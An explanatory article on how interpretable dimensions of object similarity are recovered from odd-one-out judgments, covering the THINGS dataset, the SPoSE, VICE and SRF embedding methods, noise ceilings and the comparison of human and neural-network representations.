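# Interpretable dimensions of object similarity in people and neural networks

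## Similarity spaces and the odd-one-out task

Interpretable dimensions of object similarity are properties with plain names, such as being an animal, being metallic or being red, that researchers recover from judgments of how alike objects are. People first judge how similar many objects are to one another. A statistical model then describes each object with a few dozen numbers that together reproduce the judgments. Researchers work out what property each number stands for by looking at which objects score high on it. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the results to study how people organise their knowledge of everyday things. An artificial neural network that processes images turns each image into a list of numbers, and comparing these lists gives a measure of how similar the images are. The same analysis therefore works on networks, so researchers can compare a network with people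 one property at a time.

Cognitive scientists have long studied the mind in this way. *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a survey of the field by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), describes how researchers treat a person as a black box and infer the person's internal representations from behaviour. A representation is whatever information about a thing a system holds and uses. According to the survey, these methods transfer well between different kinds of systems.

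### Similarity as a table and as a map

A similarity matrix is a table with one row and one column for each object in a set. Each cell holds a number for how similar two of the objects are, so the value is high for dog and cow and low for dog and car.

The same information can be represented as a map in which each object is a point and similar objects lie close together. Each point's coordinates are a short list of numbers describing the object. A table of these coordinates is called an embedding, and each of its columns is a dimension. Psychologists have made such maps since the 1950s with multidimensional scaling, which places the points so that the distances between them match the dissimilarities people report. Principal component analysis, another long-established method, starts from measurements of each object and finds the directions along which the objects vary most.

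The axes of a similarity map are hard to name. In ordinary multidimensional scaling, only the distances between objects matter, and rotating the map changes the coordinates but not the distances. The data therefore give no reason to prefer one set of axes to another. Animals may be on one side of the map and vehicles on the other, but the direction from one group to the other need not follow an axis. Principal component analysis does choose particular axes, but it chooses them by variance and puts each at right angles to the earlier ones, and the properties that matter to people may not line up that way. Its coordinates also run below zero, so an axis with animals at one end must have something else at the other, and a name for one end rarely fits both.

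In *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) note that the axes of such methods are often hard to interpret beyond the first few. They also point out that a similarity value doesn't show why two objects are similar. If a dog is more similar to a cow than to a car, the reason could be that the dog and cow are both alive, that they are both natural, or that they have a similar size or shape.

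### Asking people for the properties directly

A more obvious route is to ask people what properties objects have. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known attempt, a 2005 study by Ken McRae and colleagues in which hundreds of participants listed 2,526 properties for 541 objects. The properties of a hammer, for example, might include "is a tool" and "heavy". A later project collected 5,929 properties for 638 objects.

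These lists are easy to read but have gaps. A participant may write "is found in Florida" but skip "is an animal" as too obvious to mention. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), a paper on one of the fitting methods described in later sections, gives this example. The lists also treat each property as present or absent, although most properties come in degrees. And without a situation to prompt them, people think of few of the things an object can do, so hardly anyone writes that a tomato can be thrown.

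Jeffrey Binder and colleagues (2016) instead chose 65 features in advance, covering areas such as sensory, motor, emotional and social experience, and had people rate words on each one. Ratings show how strongly each feature applies, but the researchers have to know the right features before they begin. Zheng and colleagues also object that neither procedure offers a clear way to find out which features people rely on when they do something with objects.

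### One trial, and what the third object does

The odd-one-out task provides evidence about the properties without asking participants to name them. A participant sees three objects, called a triplet, and picks the one least like the other two. The remaining two count as the most similar pair. *VICE* gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. A participant could pair the suit with the car because both are manufactured, or with the flamingo, perhaps because they are similar in size. Neither answer is wrong, and the participant doesn't give a reason for the choice.

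The task is informative because the third object supplies a context that changes which property matters. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a tomato. Next to milk and a table, the tomato goes with the milk because both are food. If wine replaces the table, the milk may well go with the wine because both are drinks. Next to a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw either. Over enough triplets, each property of the tomato determines a choice at some point.

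This leads to a definition of similarity that needs no rating scale. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, define the similarity of two objects as the probability that people keep them together across varying third objects. For a set of *m* objects, with every third object counting equally, that is

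$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{m-2}\sum_{k \neq i,j} P(\text{keep } i \text{ and } j \text{ together} \mid i, j, k).$$

This averaging misses some effects of context. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997) found cases in which people reliably judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. No arrangement of fixed points can reproduce these judgments, because if A is closer to the target than B is, and B is closer than C, then A must be closer than C. *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with pictures of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model with fixed similarities picked the dog as the odd one out, leaving two vehicles. People who saw the three alongside a picture of a deer picked the canoe, leaving two pictures with animals in them. When Born and colleagues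 let the context image adjust the similarities, their model's accuracy rose by up to 15% over a version without context. An embedding fitted to odd-one-out choices does respond to the third object, as the next section shows, but its description of each object stays fixed, so it can't capture effects like these.

The odd-one-out task avoids a problem with rating scales, which is that one person's five can be another person's three. *VICE* speculates in an appendix that it also has an advantage over a similar task, in which participants see a reference object and choose the candidate most like it. The reference may suggest its own most prominent feature, and participants can then compare the candidates on that feature alone. Without a reference, they have three pairs to consider, and a single feature will seldom settle all three. Some evidence does suggest that the choice of task matters. Hebart,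 Styrnal and colleagues (2025), in *What does perceived similarity measure?*, ran eight similarity tasks with 100 online participants each. For photographs of natural objects, sorting tasks mostly picked up meaning, response-time tasks mostly picked up appearance, and choice tasks, including the odd-one-out task, picked up both. The odd-one-out task is therefore a sensible way to measure how much weight each kind of property carries.

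The mixture also depends on open instructions. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* (2026) used a version in which the experimenters told people what to judge by, such as appearance (size, colour, shape) or what an item is for. This narrows the question, because the experimenters decide in advance what kind of property counts.

### THINGS and its two sets of choices

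Most of the work in this field uses one collection of objects, THINGS. Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019, *THINGS*) built it to cover the objects that American English has everyday names for. They began with about 40,000 words that earlier participants had rated for concreteness, and kept the 8,671 nouns that scored at least 4 out of 5. Manual screening cut these to 3,397 by removing, among other things, places, people in particular roles such as doctors, imaginary creatures, and objects that people recognise only by the text on them. Merging synonyms and separating double meanings (the bat that flies, the bat that hits a ball) left 3,228 concepts. Online workers then named a photograph of each one, and the team dropped concepts that too few workers named as intended. The remaining 1,854 concepts run from aardvark to zucchini, with at least 12 photographs each and 26,107 in all.

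Covering every triplet of 1,854 objects is out of reach. The number of triplets is

$$\frac{1854 \times 1853 \times 1852}{6} \approx 1.06 \text{ billion}.$$

At the half-cent per choice that online workers later received, one answer for every triplet would cost over five million dollars. The first large study, which Martin Hebart and colleagues published in 2020, used 1.46 million choices, or 0.14% of the total. In *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary published alongside the study, Riesenhuber (2020) calls this a gambit. It can work only if the judgments depend on far fewer than 1,854 dimensions, so that a choice about one triplet carries information about many others.

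In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) extended the collection to 4.70 million choices, including the first 1.46 million, from 12,340 people. Participants saw three photographs side by side and clicked on the odd one out, typically in under three seconds. The instructions asked them to focus on the object and did not define what makes something the odd one out. The team discarded about 15% of the raw data, from workers who answered too fast, too repetitively or with inconsistent personal details.

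Even the larger set covers only about 0.44% of the triplets. In the choices available for modelling, each pair of objects appears about eight times on average, although there are 1,852 possible third objects. Eight choices are far too few to estimate a cell of the similarity matrix by counting. The task also used one photograph per object and no labels, so a judgment about cars is strictly a judgment about one picture of a car, including its colour.

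### Chance level and noise ceiling

To test a model of these choices, researchers have it predict the odd one out on triplets it has not seen and count how often it matches a person's choice. Random guessing matches one time in three, which is the chance level. No model can match people every time, because people disagree about some triplets. Nearly everyone picks the candelabra when the other objects are a cat and a dog, but people disagree more when the other objects are a knife and a table. If 50% of people would leave out the table, the best possible prediction is "table", and it will be wrong half the time.

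The noise ceiling is the average of that best possible result over many triplets. The 2020 study estimated it by collecting 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets and taking the share of the most popular answer. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) reports the result as 67.22%, give or take about one point. This estimate runs slightly high because the most popular answer in a sample of 25 is ahead partly by chance. The useful range for accuracies in this field is therefore 33% to about 67%, and a model that is right on 64% of triplets is about nine tenths of the way up that range.

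The 67% ceiling applies to models that make the same prediction for everybody. When Hebart and colleagues showed the same person the same triplet twice, the ceiling was 86%. They treat this as an upper bound because only 16 to 20 other trials separated the two showings, so people may have remembered their answer. The gap is still wide, and a good part of the apparent noise in the pooled data is probably consistent differences between people. An embedding fitted to everyone's choices together averages those differences out.

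### Networks, and the limits of a single score

A neural network for images is a chain of layers. Given an image, each layer combines the previous layer's numbers into new ones, called its activations. The final layer of an image classifier gives one score per category. The activations of the layer before it, the penultimate layer, are the network's last internal summary of the image. In VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, the penultimate layer has 4,096 activations.

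Researchers can measure the similarity of two images from the network's activations with either the dot product or cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies the two activation vectors position by position and adds up the products. Cosine similarity does the same after scaling each vector to length 1. For a triplet of images, researchers compute the similarity of each of the three pairs. The image outside the most similar pair is the network's odd one out.

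Mahner and colleagues used the penultimate layer of VGG-16 because it is closest to the network's output behaviour and matched human similarities best. The penultimate layer is a reasonable default, but it is not the best match for every network. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks trained with the most common classification objective agreed with people better at the final layer than at the penultimate one, while the penultimate layer often did better under other training objectives.

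Researchers can score a network's overall agreement with people by the share of triplets on which both pick the same odd one out. They can also use representational similarity analysis, in which they compute a similarity matrix for each system and correlate the two. Such scores are good for ranking networks, and Muttenthaler and colleagues used them to show that a network's training data and objective affect its agreement with people far more than its size or architecture does.

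These scores are much less useful for explaining why a network agrees or disagrees with people. Two networks could each match people on half of the triplets, yet one might go wrong where people group objects by kind and the other where people group them by colour. A network can also make the same choice as a person for a different reason. A person who leaves the car out of dog, cow and car is probably thinking of animals, but a network could make that choice based on fur texture or the grass in the background. Mahner and colleagues note that, without an explicit hypothesis about the cause, a single number gives the degree of alignment but not what determines it. A researcher who already suspects a property can build a matrix for it and correlate that with the data, but the test is weak when many other properties also shape the data, and it cannot reveal a property that nobody thought of.

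Their alternative is to give the network the same odd-one-out task as the human participants. The same method then fits one embedding to the network's choices and another to the human choices, producing a list of dimensions in the same format for each.

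## Fitting a sparse non-negative embedding to choices

Researchers fit an embedding by looking for loadings that would make the recorded choices likely. Three methods do this for odd-one-out data. SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding) and its successor VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings) predict individual choices. SRF (Similarity-Based Representation Factorization), which appeared in 2026, first turns the choices into a similarity matrix and then fits the embedding to that matrix.

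### From loadings to a predicted choice

In SPoSE each object has a loading on each of *d* dimensions, and no loading is below zero. The similarity of objects *i* and *j* is the dot product of their loadings:

$$S_{ij} = \sum_{f=1}^{d} x_{if}\,x_{jf}$$

A dimension adds to a pair's similarity only if both objects have the property, and it adds most when both have a lot of it. A softmax then turns the similarities of the three pairs into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The probability that a person keeps *i* and *j* together and leaves out *k* is

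$$P(\{i,j\}\mid i,j,k) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

Here is a small example with made-up loadings on three dimensions.

| | Animal-related | Tool-related | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lobster | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The cat and the lobster share only the animal dimension, and the lobster and the fire engine share only redness.

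| Pair kept together | Similarity | Exponential | Odd one out | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, lobster | 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 | 11.02 | Fire engine | 0.67 |
| Lobster, fire engine | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 4.48 | Cat | 0.27 |
| Cat, fire engine | 0 | 1.00 | Lobster | 0.06 |

The model predicts the fire engine, but it also assigns a probability of about a quarter to the cat, which someone matching by colour would choose.

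The probability of keeping two objects together depends on the third object, even though the loadings stay fixed. The cat and the lobster have a similarity of 2.4 in any triplet. Replacing the fire engine with a hammer with loadings (0, 2, 0) raises the probability of keeping them together to 0.85. Replacing it with a dog that has the same loadings as the cat lowers the probability to 0.14, because the cat and the dog have a similarity of 4.

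Loadings have no upper limit. Doubling every loading in the example multiplies the similarities by four and raises the probability of the fire engine from 0.67 to 0.97, so the overall size of the loadings reflects how consistently people choose. Zheng and colleagues left the loadings unscaled for this reason. They also tried using the distance between objects instead of the dot product, but it predicted slightly worse.

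### Why the loadings are non-negative and mostly zero

A non-negative loading can be read as the degree to which an object has a property, with zero meaning that it lacks the property. If loadings could be negative, two objects with −1 on the red dimension would gain similarity from both not being red, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. A cat and a lobster could also both have high animal loadings but a similarity near zero, because another dimension subtracted what the animal dimension added. A researcher would then have to look at all the dimensions together to understand any one of them.

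Most properties don't apply to most things, and a sparse embedding reflects this. In the first SPoSE embedding, the median object had non-zero loadings on 14 of the 49 dimensions, with a range of 3 to 29 across objects. Sparse dimensions are also easier to name, because only a limited group of objects scores high on each.

With both constraints in place, the dot product combines two older accounts of similarity. One holds that people count the features two things share, and the other that things have positions on continuous scales, with similar things close together. Zheng and colleagues point out that their model behaves like feature counting when two of the three objects belong to one category, since those two share many more dimensions with each other than with the third. When all three are animals, they share nearly all their dimensions, and the sizes of the loadings decide the choice.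 If the three have almost nothing in common, a single property such as redness may decide the choice, and the size of its loading then expresses how much that property stands out.

### SPoSE

SPoSE starts from random loadings and adjusts them to minimise

$$-\sum_{s=1}^{n}\log P_s \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{f=1}^{d} x_{if} \qquad\text{with all } x_{if}\ge 0,$$

where *P<sub>s</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to the participant's answer in trial *s*. (The formula in Zheng and colleagues' paper lacks the first minus sign. Minimising it as printed would make the participants' answers as unlikely as possible. *VICE* has the sign right.)

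The first term is large when the model gives low probabilities to the choices people made. In the worked triplet, a trial adds 0.40 to this term if the participant picks the fire engine and 2.80 if the participant picks the lobster. If the model gave each object a probability of one third, every trial would add 1.10.

The second term is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the loadings multiplied by a constant, λ. Suppose the participant picks the fire engine in one trial. The first term then pushes the cat's loadings in the direction (0.40, −0.03, 0.24), towards the lobster's and slightly away from the fire engine's. The push on the animal dimension is sensible, but the cat's red loading is also pushed up only because the lobster happens to be red, since one trial gives no evidence about which property the participant used. In other trials the cat appears with red things that people don't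 match it with, and these push its red loading back down. The penalty pulls every positive loading towards zero with the same force, so a loading stays positive only if enough trials support it. The cat's tool loading is already zero, and the constraint stops it from going lower.

The penalty also discourages duplicate dimensions. Suppose the embedding had two identical animal dimensions, with the cat at 1.41 on each instead of 2 on one. If the other animals' loadings were split in the same way, all the similarities would be unchanged, but the cat's loadings would sum to 2.83 instead of 2. SPoSE therefore tends to merge the two dimensions. A penalty on the squared loadings would not have this effect, because the cat's squared loadings sum to 4 either way. The penalty and the non-negativity constraint also help with the rotation problem of ordinary multidimensional scaling. Rotating the axes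 leaves every dot product unchanged, but it usually spreads the loadings over more dimensions, which increases the penalty, or makes some of them negative, which the constraint forbids.

SPoSE can merge two distinct properties into one dimension if they mostly occur in the same objects. When Hebart and colleagues refitted it to the larger set of 4.70 million choices, some mixed dimensions split into separate ones, including one that had combined being a plant with being green.

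Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and fitted them to 90% of the choices, going through those choices 1,000 times. They tried values of λ from 0.0070 to 0.0100 and kept 0.008, which best predicted the remaining 10%. They then discarded the dimensions that had shrunk to almost zero. The best λ depends on the data and on whether the software sums or averages the two terms, so 0.008 is no guide for another study.

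The resulting embedding predicted 63.7% of choices on new triplets, against a noise ceiling of 67.3%. The best competing representation, 300-dimensional word vectors derived from text, predicted 49.3%.

A harder test used 48 objects from 48 different categories. The team collected answers for all 17,296 triplets of these objects, then refitted SPoSE without any triplet that contained two of them. The model's predictions for each pair therefore relied on triplets in which the two objects appeared separately. It predicted 59.2% of the choices correctly, and its predicted similarities correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones. This is good evidence that a small fraction of all triplets is enough to recover the broad similarity structure.

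Refitting the embedding to the larger dataset did not improve its overall accuracy, with 64.1% of choices predicted correctly. However, the refit embedding better matched people's ratings of similarity within categories, such as among animals or among vehicles, in seven of eight existing datasets.

### VICE

SPoSE gives a single value for each loading without indicating its uncertainty. VICE gives each loading a mean and a spread. For example, a lobster might have a mean of 1.0 on red. If the spread is 0.1, values between about 0.8 and 1.2 are plausible, but if it is 0.6, we can infer little from the data about how red people find the lobster. Later analyses use the mean as the loading.

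*VICE* also replaces the L1 penalty, for two reasons. First, the penalty shrinks large loadings as strongly as small ones. SPoSE's predictions depend mostly on 6 to 11 large loadings per object, and raising λ to remove small loadings shrinks these too. Second, the penalty amounts to a prior, an assumption about how loadings are distributed. Under the L1 prior, values are most common at zero and become steadily rarer as they increase, but the histograms of the two most important SPoSE dimensions had a cluster of values at zero and a broad spread of larger ones.

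VICE therefore uses a spike-and-slab prior, which mixes two bell curves centred on zero:

$$p(x) = \pi\, N(x;\,0,\,\sigma_{\text{spike}}^2) + (1-\pi)\, N(x;\,0,\,\sigma_{\text{slab}}^2)$$

The narrow curve, called the spike, describes the loadings of objects to which the dimension doesn't apply, and the wide curve, called the slab, describes the loadings of objects to which it does. By default, the spike has a width of 0.25, the slab has a width of 1, and the two have equal weight. With these settings, a loading of 0.1 is almost four times as likely to come from the spike as from the slab, while a loading of 1 is over 400 times as likely to come from the slab. The prior can therefore separate whether a property applies from how strongly it applies, which the L1 penalty can't do with its single constant.

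The exact probability distribution over embeddings is too complicated to calculate. VICE approximates it with an independent bell curve for each loading, an approach known as variational inference, and chooses the means *μ* and spreads *σ* that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{1}{n}\big(\log q(X)-\log p(X)\big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\log P_s\right]$$

Here *X* is the whole table of loadings, *q* is the approximation and *p* is the prior. The training loop repeats these steps:

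1. Draw a random number for every loading from a standard bell curve, multiply it by the loading's spread and add the mean. This produces one plausible embedding.
2. Set any negative values to zero.
3. Compute the three similarities for a triplet and the probability of the participant's answer, exactly as in SPoSE.
4. Add a complexity cost for departing from the prior, divided by the number of triplets.
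5. Adjust all the means and spreads slightly to reduce the total.

If the choices depend heavily on a loading, a wide spread produces many draws that predict badly, so fitting narrows the spread. If the choices hardly depend on the loading, the complexity penalty pulls it towards the prior. To predict a new choice, the researchers average the probabilities from many draws, 50 in their main test.

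The complexity cost is divided by *n*, so the prior matters less as the data grow. This explains why VICE and SPoSE are about equally accurate on large datasets. Fitted to the full set of nearly 1.5 million THINGS choices, VICE reached an accuracy of 0.638 and SPoSE 0.637, with a ceiling of 0.673. They were also about equally good at predicting how people's answers were split on each triplet. On two other datasets, one of 2,372 adjectives and one of 36 foods, SPoSE was ahead by half a percentage point or less, which was not statistically significant. VICE used fewer dimensions than SPoSE on THINGS and on the foods.

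The difference appears when data are scarce. With 5% of the training choices, roughly 65,000, SPoSE did only slightly better than guessing, while VICE did much better. With 10%, SPoSE's accuracy varied widely between random starts and between subsets of the data, while VICE's was steady. But these tests used the full validation set of around 145,000 choices for both methods, and a laboratory with only 65,000 choices in total would have far fewer for tuning. VICE seems to need little tuning, since its default settings came within 1.5 percentage points of the best ones on all three full datasets.

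### SRF

SRF doesn't model single trials. Mahner and colleagues (2026) first count, for each pair of objects, how many triplets contained both (*m<sub>ij</sub>*) and in how many of these the participant kept them together (*c<sub>ij</sub>*). The estimated similarity is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{m_{ij}+2}$$

A pair that participants saw 8 times and kept together 5 times gets an estimate of (5 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.6, instead of the raw proportion of 0.625. This adjustment, called Laplace smoothing, has a larger effect on rarely shown pairs. A pair that appeared once and stayed together gets 0.67 instead of 1. Because the smoothing pulls every estimate towards 0.5, but the average pair stays together only a third of the time, it slightly overstates the similarity of rarely shown pairs.

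The next step is to find a table *W* of non-negative loadings, with one row per object, whose dot products reproduce the matrix *S* of these estimates. In matrix notation, *S* ≈ *WW*<sup>⊤</sup>. Some pairs never appeared together in any triplet. The formula above would give them 0.5, but that number would have no data behind it. SRF leaves them out with a mask *M*, which is 1 for each observed pair and 0 for the others:

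$$\min_{W\ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert M\odot(S-WW^{\top})\rVert_F^2$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the tables cell by cell, and the double bars mean the sum of the squared remaining errors. There is no L1 penalty because the non-negativity constraint already tends to produce many loadings near zero.

To solve this, the algorithm keeps a complete working copy of the similarity matrix and alternates between two updates. It first adjusts *W* to fit the copy. It then updates the copy, setting each observed cell to a compromise between the data and the prediction from *W*, and each unobserved cell to the prediction alone. Correction terms push the copy and *WW*<sup>⊤</sup> to agree, and the cycle repeats until they do. After fitting, *WW*<sup>⊤</sup> contains a predicted similarity for every pair, including those that no participant saw.

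Mahner and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true dimensions. Leaving the missing cells out of the fit recovered those dimensions better than the simpler approach of filling the cells first, for example with the median similarity or with values from similar objects.

On the 4.70 million THINGS choices, SRF predicted 63.97% of held-out answers and the published SPoSE embedding predicted 64.12%, with a ceiling of 67.67%. SRF used 35 dimensions, about half as many as SPoSE. Similarities from both embeddings correlated at 0.90 with separate human data for 48 objects. Averaging over the third object therefore loses very little on this dataset.

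SRF could lose more on other datasets. Its mask records only whether a pair appeared, so a pair with two trials counts as much in the fit as a pair with twenty. SPoSE and VICE avoid this because every trial enters their objectives separately. SRF also assumes that the gaps in the matrix are random. If an experimenter showed dogs mostly alongside other animals, a low score for a pair of dogs would partly reflect how similar the third animal was to them. SPoSE and VICE account for the third object in each prediction, so they should cope better with this design.

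### Choosing a method

SPoSE suits large sets of odd-one-out choices, especially when the researcher wants to compare the result with earlier SPoSE embeddings. Bockes, Hebart and Lingnau (2025), in *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions*, chose it partly for that reason. They collected 1.25 million choices from 6,036 people about 768 short videos of human actions, and fitted SPoSE to these choices starting from 100 random dimensions.

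VICE is the better choice for smaller datasets and whenever the uncertainty of a loading matters. It also accepts judgments of which of two candidates better matches a reference item, in which case the softmax runs over two pairs instead of three. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* used VICE on such judgments of wood images and obtained nine dimensions that predicted 76.9% of held-out choices. That figure is not comparable with the 64% for THINGS, because chance accuracy is 50% with two options and 33% with three. Mahner and colleagues (2025) also used VICE when comparing people with a neural network.

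*VICE* also provides a way to estimate how many choices a study needs. With conservative settings, the accuracy on new triplets will almost certainly fall no more than 10 percentage points below the accuracy on the training triplets if the number of choices is at least

$$n = 50\,\big(m\,d\,\log 5 + \log 1000\big)$$

The formula gives about 81,000 choices for 100 objects and 10 dimensions, and 7.3 million for the 1,854 THINGS objects and 49 dimensions. The first SPoSE fit got good results with a fifth as many as the larger figure, so the formula seems conservative. But it covers only prediction accuracy, and enough data to predict choices may still be too little to determine the dimensions.

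SRF is the natural choice when the data are already similarities, such as ratings of pairs, or when a researcher can compute similarities directly from brain recordings or network activations. To use SPoSE or VICE, the researcher would first have to generate artificial odd-one-out choices from the similarities. SRF also works with very incomplete data. Mahner and colleagues applied it to a word-association dataset in which only 1.27% of the word pairs had a positive association, and the resulting dimensions predicted separate ratings of the words, with correlations from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for pleasantness. For odd-one-out choices from a well-randomised design, the methods are so close in accuracy that a researcher can reasonably choose the most convenient one.

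All three methods assume that similarity is a sum of separate contributions. If redness mattered a lot to the similarity of two fruits but hardly at all to that of two vehicles, none of the methods could represent this with a single red dimension. The difference would have to appear as two dimensions or as prediction error.

### One embedding for all participants

The three methods also fit one set of loadings to everyone's choices. The probabilities in SPoSE therefore reflect both each person's inconsistency and lasting differences between people. Those differences are probably substantial, because the noise ceiling is much higher within one person than across people.

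One remedy is to keep the dimensions common to all and let people differ in how much weight they give to each. In the dot product, person *p* would have a weight *w<sub>pf</sub>* for each dimension:

$$S^{(p)}_{ij} = \sum_{f=1}^{d} w_{pf}\,x_{if}\,x_{jf}$$

If someone gives red a weight of 2 and every other dimension a weight of 1 in the worked triplet, the similarity of lobster and fire engine doubles to 3. The cat becomes the most likely odd one out, with a probability of 0.63, and the fire engine's probability drops to 0.34.

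Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested this idea on ten public datasets, including odd-one-out judgments of faces. A model that treated everyone alike predicted 58.8% of the choices made by people whose data were not used in training. When the model estimated personal weights from 20 of a person's triplets, it predicted 65.0% of that person's other choices. The gain was almost as large for faces that neither the person nor the model had seen before. Letting people also mix or reverse the dimensions brought no clear further improvement on these judgments, so people seemed to differ in how much weight they gave each dimension. Faces are a much narrower set than the THINGS objects, so the gain for everyday objects could be larger or smaller.

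Higashi did find reversals in ratings of how much people liked artworks, where 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the majority on a scale from abstract to figurative. But two people who disagree about whether abstract painting is good may still agree on which paintings are alike, so this is weaker evidence against a shared set of dimensions for similarity.

The size of a dimension in a pooled embedding is ambiguous. Moderate loadings on red could mean that everyone gives colour some weight, or that a minority sorts largely by colour while the rest ignore it.

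## Deciding how many dimensions to keep

Researchers who fit an embedding have to decide how many dimensions to keep. The choices don't give this number directly, and published embeddings of the same 1,854 THINGS objects range from 35 to 68 dimensions.

| Method | Choices collected | Dimensions | Rule for keeping dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPoSE | 1.46 million | 49 | At least one object has a loading of 0.1 or more |
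| SPoSE | 4.70 million | 66 | Same |
| VICE | 1.46 million | 44 (average of 20 fits) | More than 5 objects have a loading above zero with 95% probability |
| VICE | 4.70 million | 68 | Same |
| SRF | 4.70 million | 35 | The number that best predicts hidden similarities |

The figure of 68 dimensions comes from the 2025 comparison of people with VGG-16 by Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues. SPoSE and VICE both find more dimensions when they have more data. On the smaller set, SPoSE averaged 52 dimensions over 20 fits, compared with 44 for VICE, but on the larger set VICE has two more than SPoSE. The number also depends on what people are judging. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports 36 dimensions from 1.8 million judgments of 600 photographs of materials.

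### SPoSE: a threshold on small loadings

After fitting SPoSE, researchers remove the dimensions that the penalty has shrunk to almost zero, so the number they keep depends on the threshold they choose. For the larger THINGS set, Hebart and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and, after fitting, removed every dimension whose loadings were all below 0.1.

The threshold barely reduces accuracy. If two objects both load just under 0.1 on a dimension, it adds less than 0.01 to their similarity, which changes a probability of one third by about 0.2 percentage points. But the data give no particular reason to choose 0.1, and *VICE* criticises the rule as ad hoc. A dimension can also be kept because of only two or three objects, which is too few to name it with confidence.

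More data produce more dimensions because, for a given λ, the strength of the penalty on a loading stays the same while the evidence for the loading grows with the number of trials. A weak property can be missing from a fit to one million choices but appear in a fit to four million. Some of the added dimensions are finer versions of old ones, such as a dessert dimension where the smaller dataset produced only a food dimension.

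Before collecting the larger set, Hebart and colleagues estimated where this growth would stop. They fitted SPoSE to subsets of the first 1.46 million choices, in steps of 100,000, and drew a levelling-off curve through the average dimension counts. The curve approached a limit of 67.5 dimensions, with a 95% confidence interval from 61.9 to 74.8, and predicted about 66.5 for 4.5 to 5 million choices. The full set gave 66, close to the prediction, although that count comes from one fit, which the team picked from 72 because its dimensions were the most reproducible.

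### VICE: counting the objects that clearly have the property

VICE estimates a mean and a spread for every loading, so a researcher can calculate the probability that a loading is above zero. For a mean of 0.3, that probability is 99.9% if the spread is 0.1, but only 84% if the spread is 0.3. For each dimension, VICE counts the objects whose loadings have at least a 95% probability of being above zero, and drops the dimension if there are 5 or fewer. The number 5 comes from studies in which people list the properties of objects, where researchers commonly use it as a reliability threshold.

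The number of dimensions kept again rises with the data, because more choices narrow the spreads and more objects reach 95%. The starting number seems to matter little, since *VICE* found in preliminary runs that all sufficiently large starting numbers led to similar embeddings after pruning. The researcher stops fitting when the number of dimensions kept hasn't changed for, say, 500 passes through the data.

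VICE's rule is easier to defend than SPoSE's, but it is much stricter for small collections. Six objects are 0.3% of THINGS but a sixth of a set of 36. On the 36 foods, VICE kept 5 dimensions on average and SPoSE kept 16, with almost the same accuracy. On 2,372 adjectives, VICE kept 21 on average and SPoSE kept 22. A researcher with a few dozen objects should probably lower the threshold, or at least check which dimensions VICE has removed.

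### SRF: predicting hidden similarities

Mahner and colleagues (2026) choose the number of dimensions by cross-validation. They hide some cells of the similarity matrix, fit SRF to the rest with a given number of dimensions, and measure the error on the hidden cells. They repeat this 25 times for each candidate number, keep the number with the lowest average error, and refit SRF to all the data. The hidden cells are harder to predict when the embedding has too few dimensions to capture the structure in the matrix, or so many that it fits noise in the other cells.

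Hiding cells of the similarity matrix at random can fail because the cells depend on one another. Suppose similarity came only from an animal dimension, on which a dog has a loading of 2, a cat 1.5 and a lobster 1. Multiplying the loadings gives the dog a similarity of 4 with itself, 3 with the cat and 2 with the lobster. Hiding the similarity of the cat and the lobster tests nothing, because it can be calculated from the other three: 3 × 2 / 4 = 1.5.

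With *r* dimensions, *r* reference objects can do what the dog does here. If *I* is the set of reference objects, then for any objects *p* and *q*

$$S_{pq} = S_{p,I}\; S_I^{-1}\; S_{I,q}$$

where *S<sub>I</sub>* holds the similarities among the reference objects, and the other two terms hold the similarities of *p* and *q* to them. The formula works whenever *S<sub>I</sub>* has an inverse, which it almost always does. For *n* objects it needs *nr* − *r*(*r* + 1)/2 pairs. With 1,854 objects and 35 dimensions that is 64,260 pairs, less than 4% of the 1.72 million in the matrix.

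Ordinary five-part cross-validation fits the model to 80% of the cells, and without noise these would determine the hidden ones. Every embedding with at least the true number of dimensions would then predict the hidden cells perfectly, and the error curve would flatten instead of turning upwards. With noise, larger models can score better by matching values that the training cells already imply, and the procedure then selects too many dimensions.

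Mahner and colleagues therefore start by finding the smallest random share of the matrix's cells that preserves 90% of its main structure, as measured by its leading eigenvalues. They limit each training set to that share and hold out the rest, aiming to leave too few training cells to determine the held-out ones.

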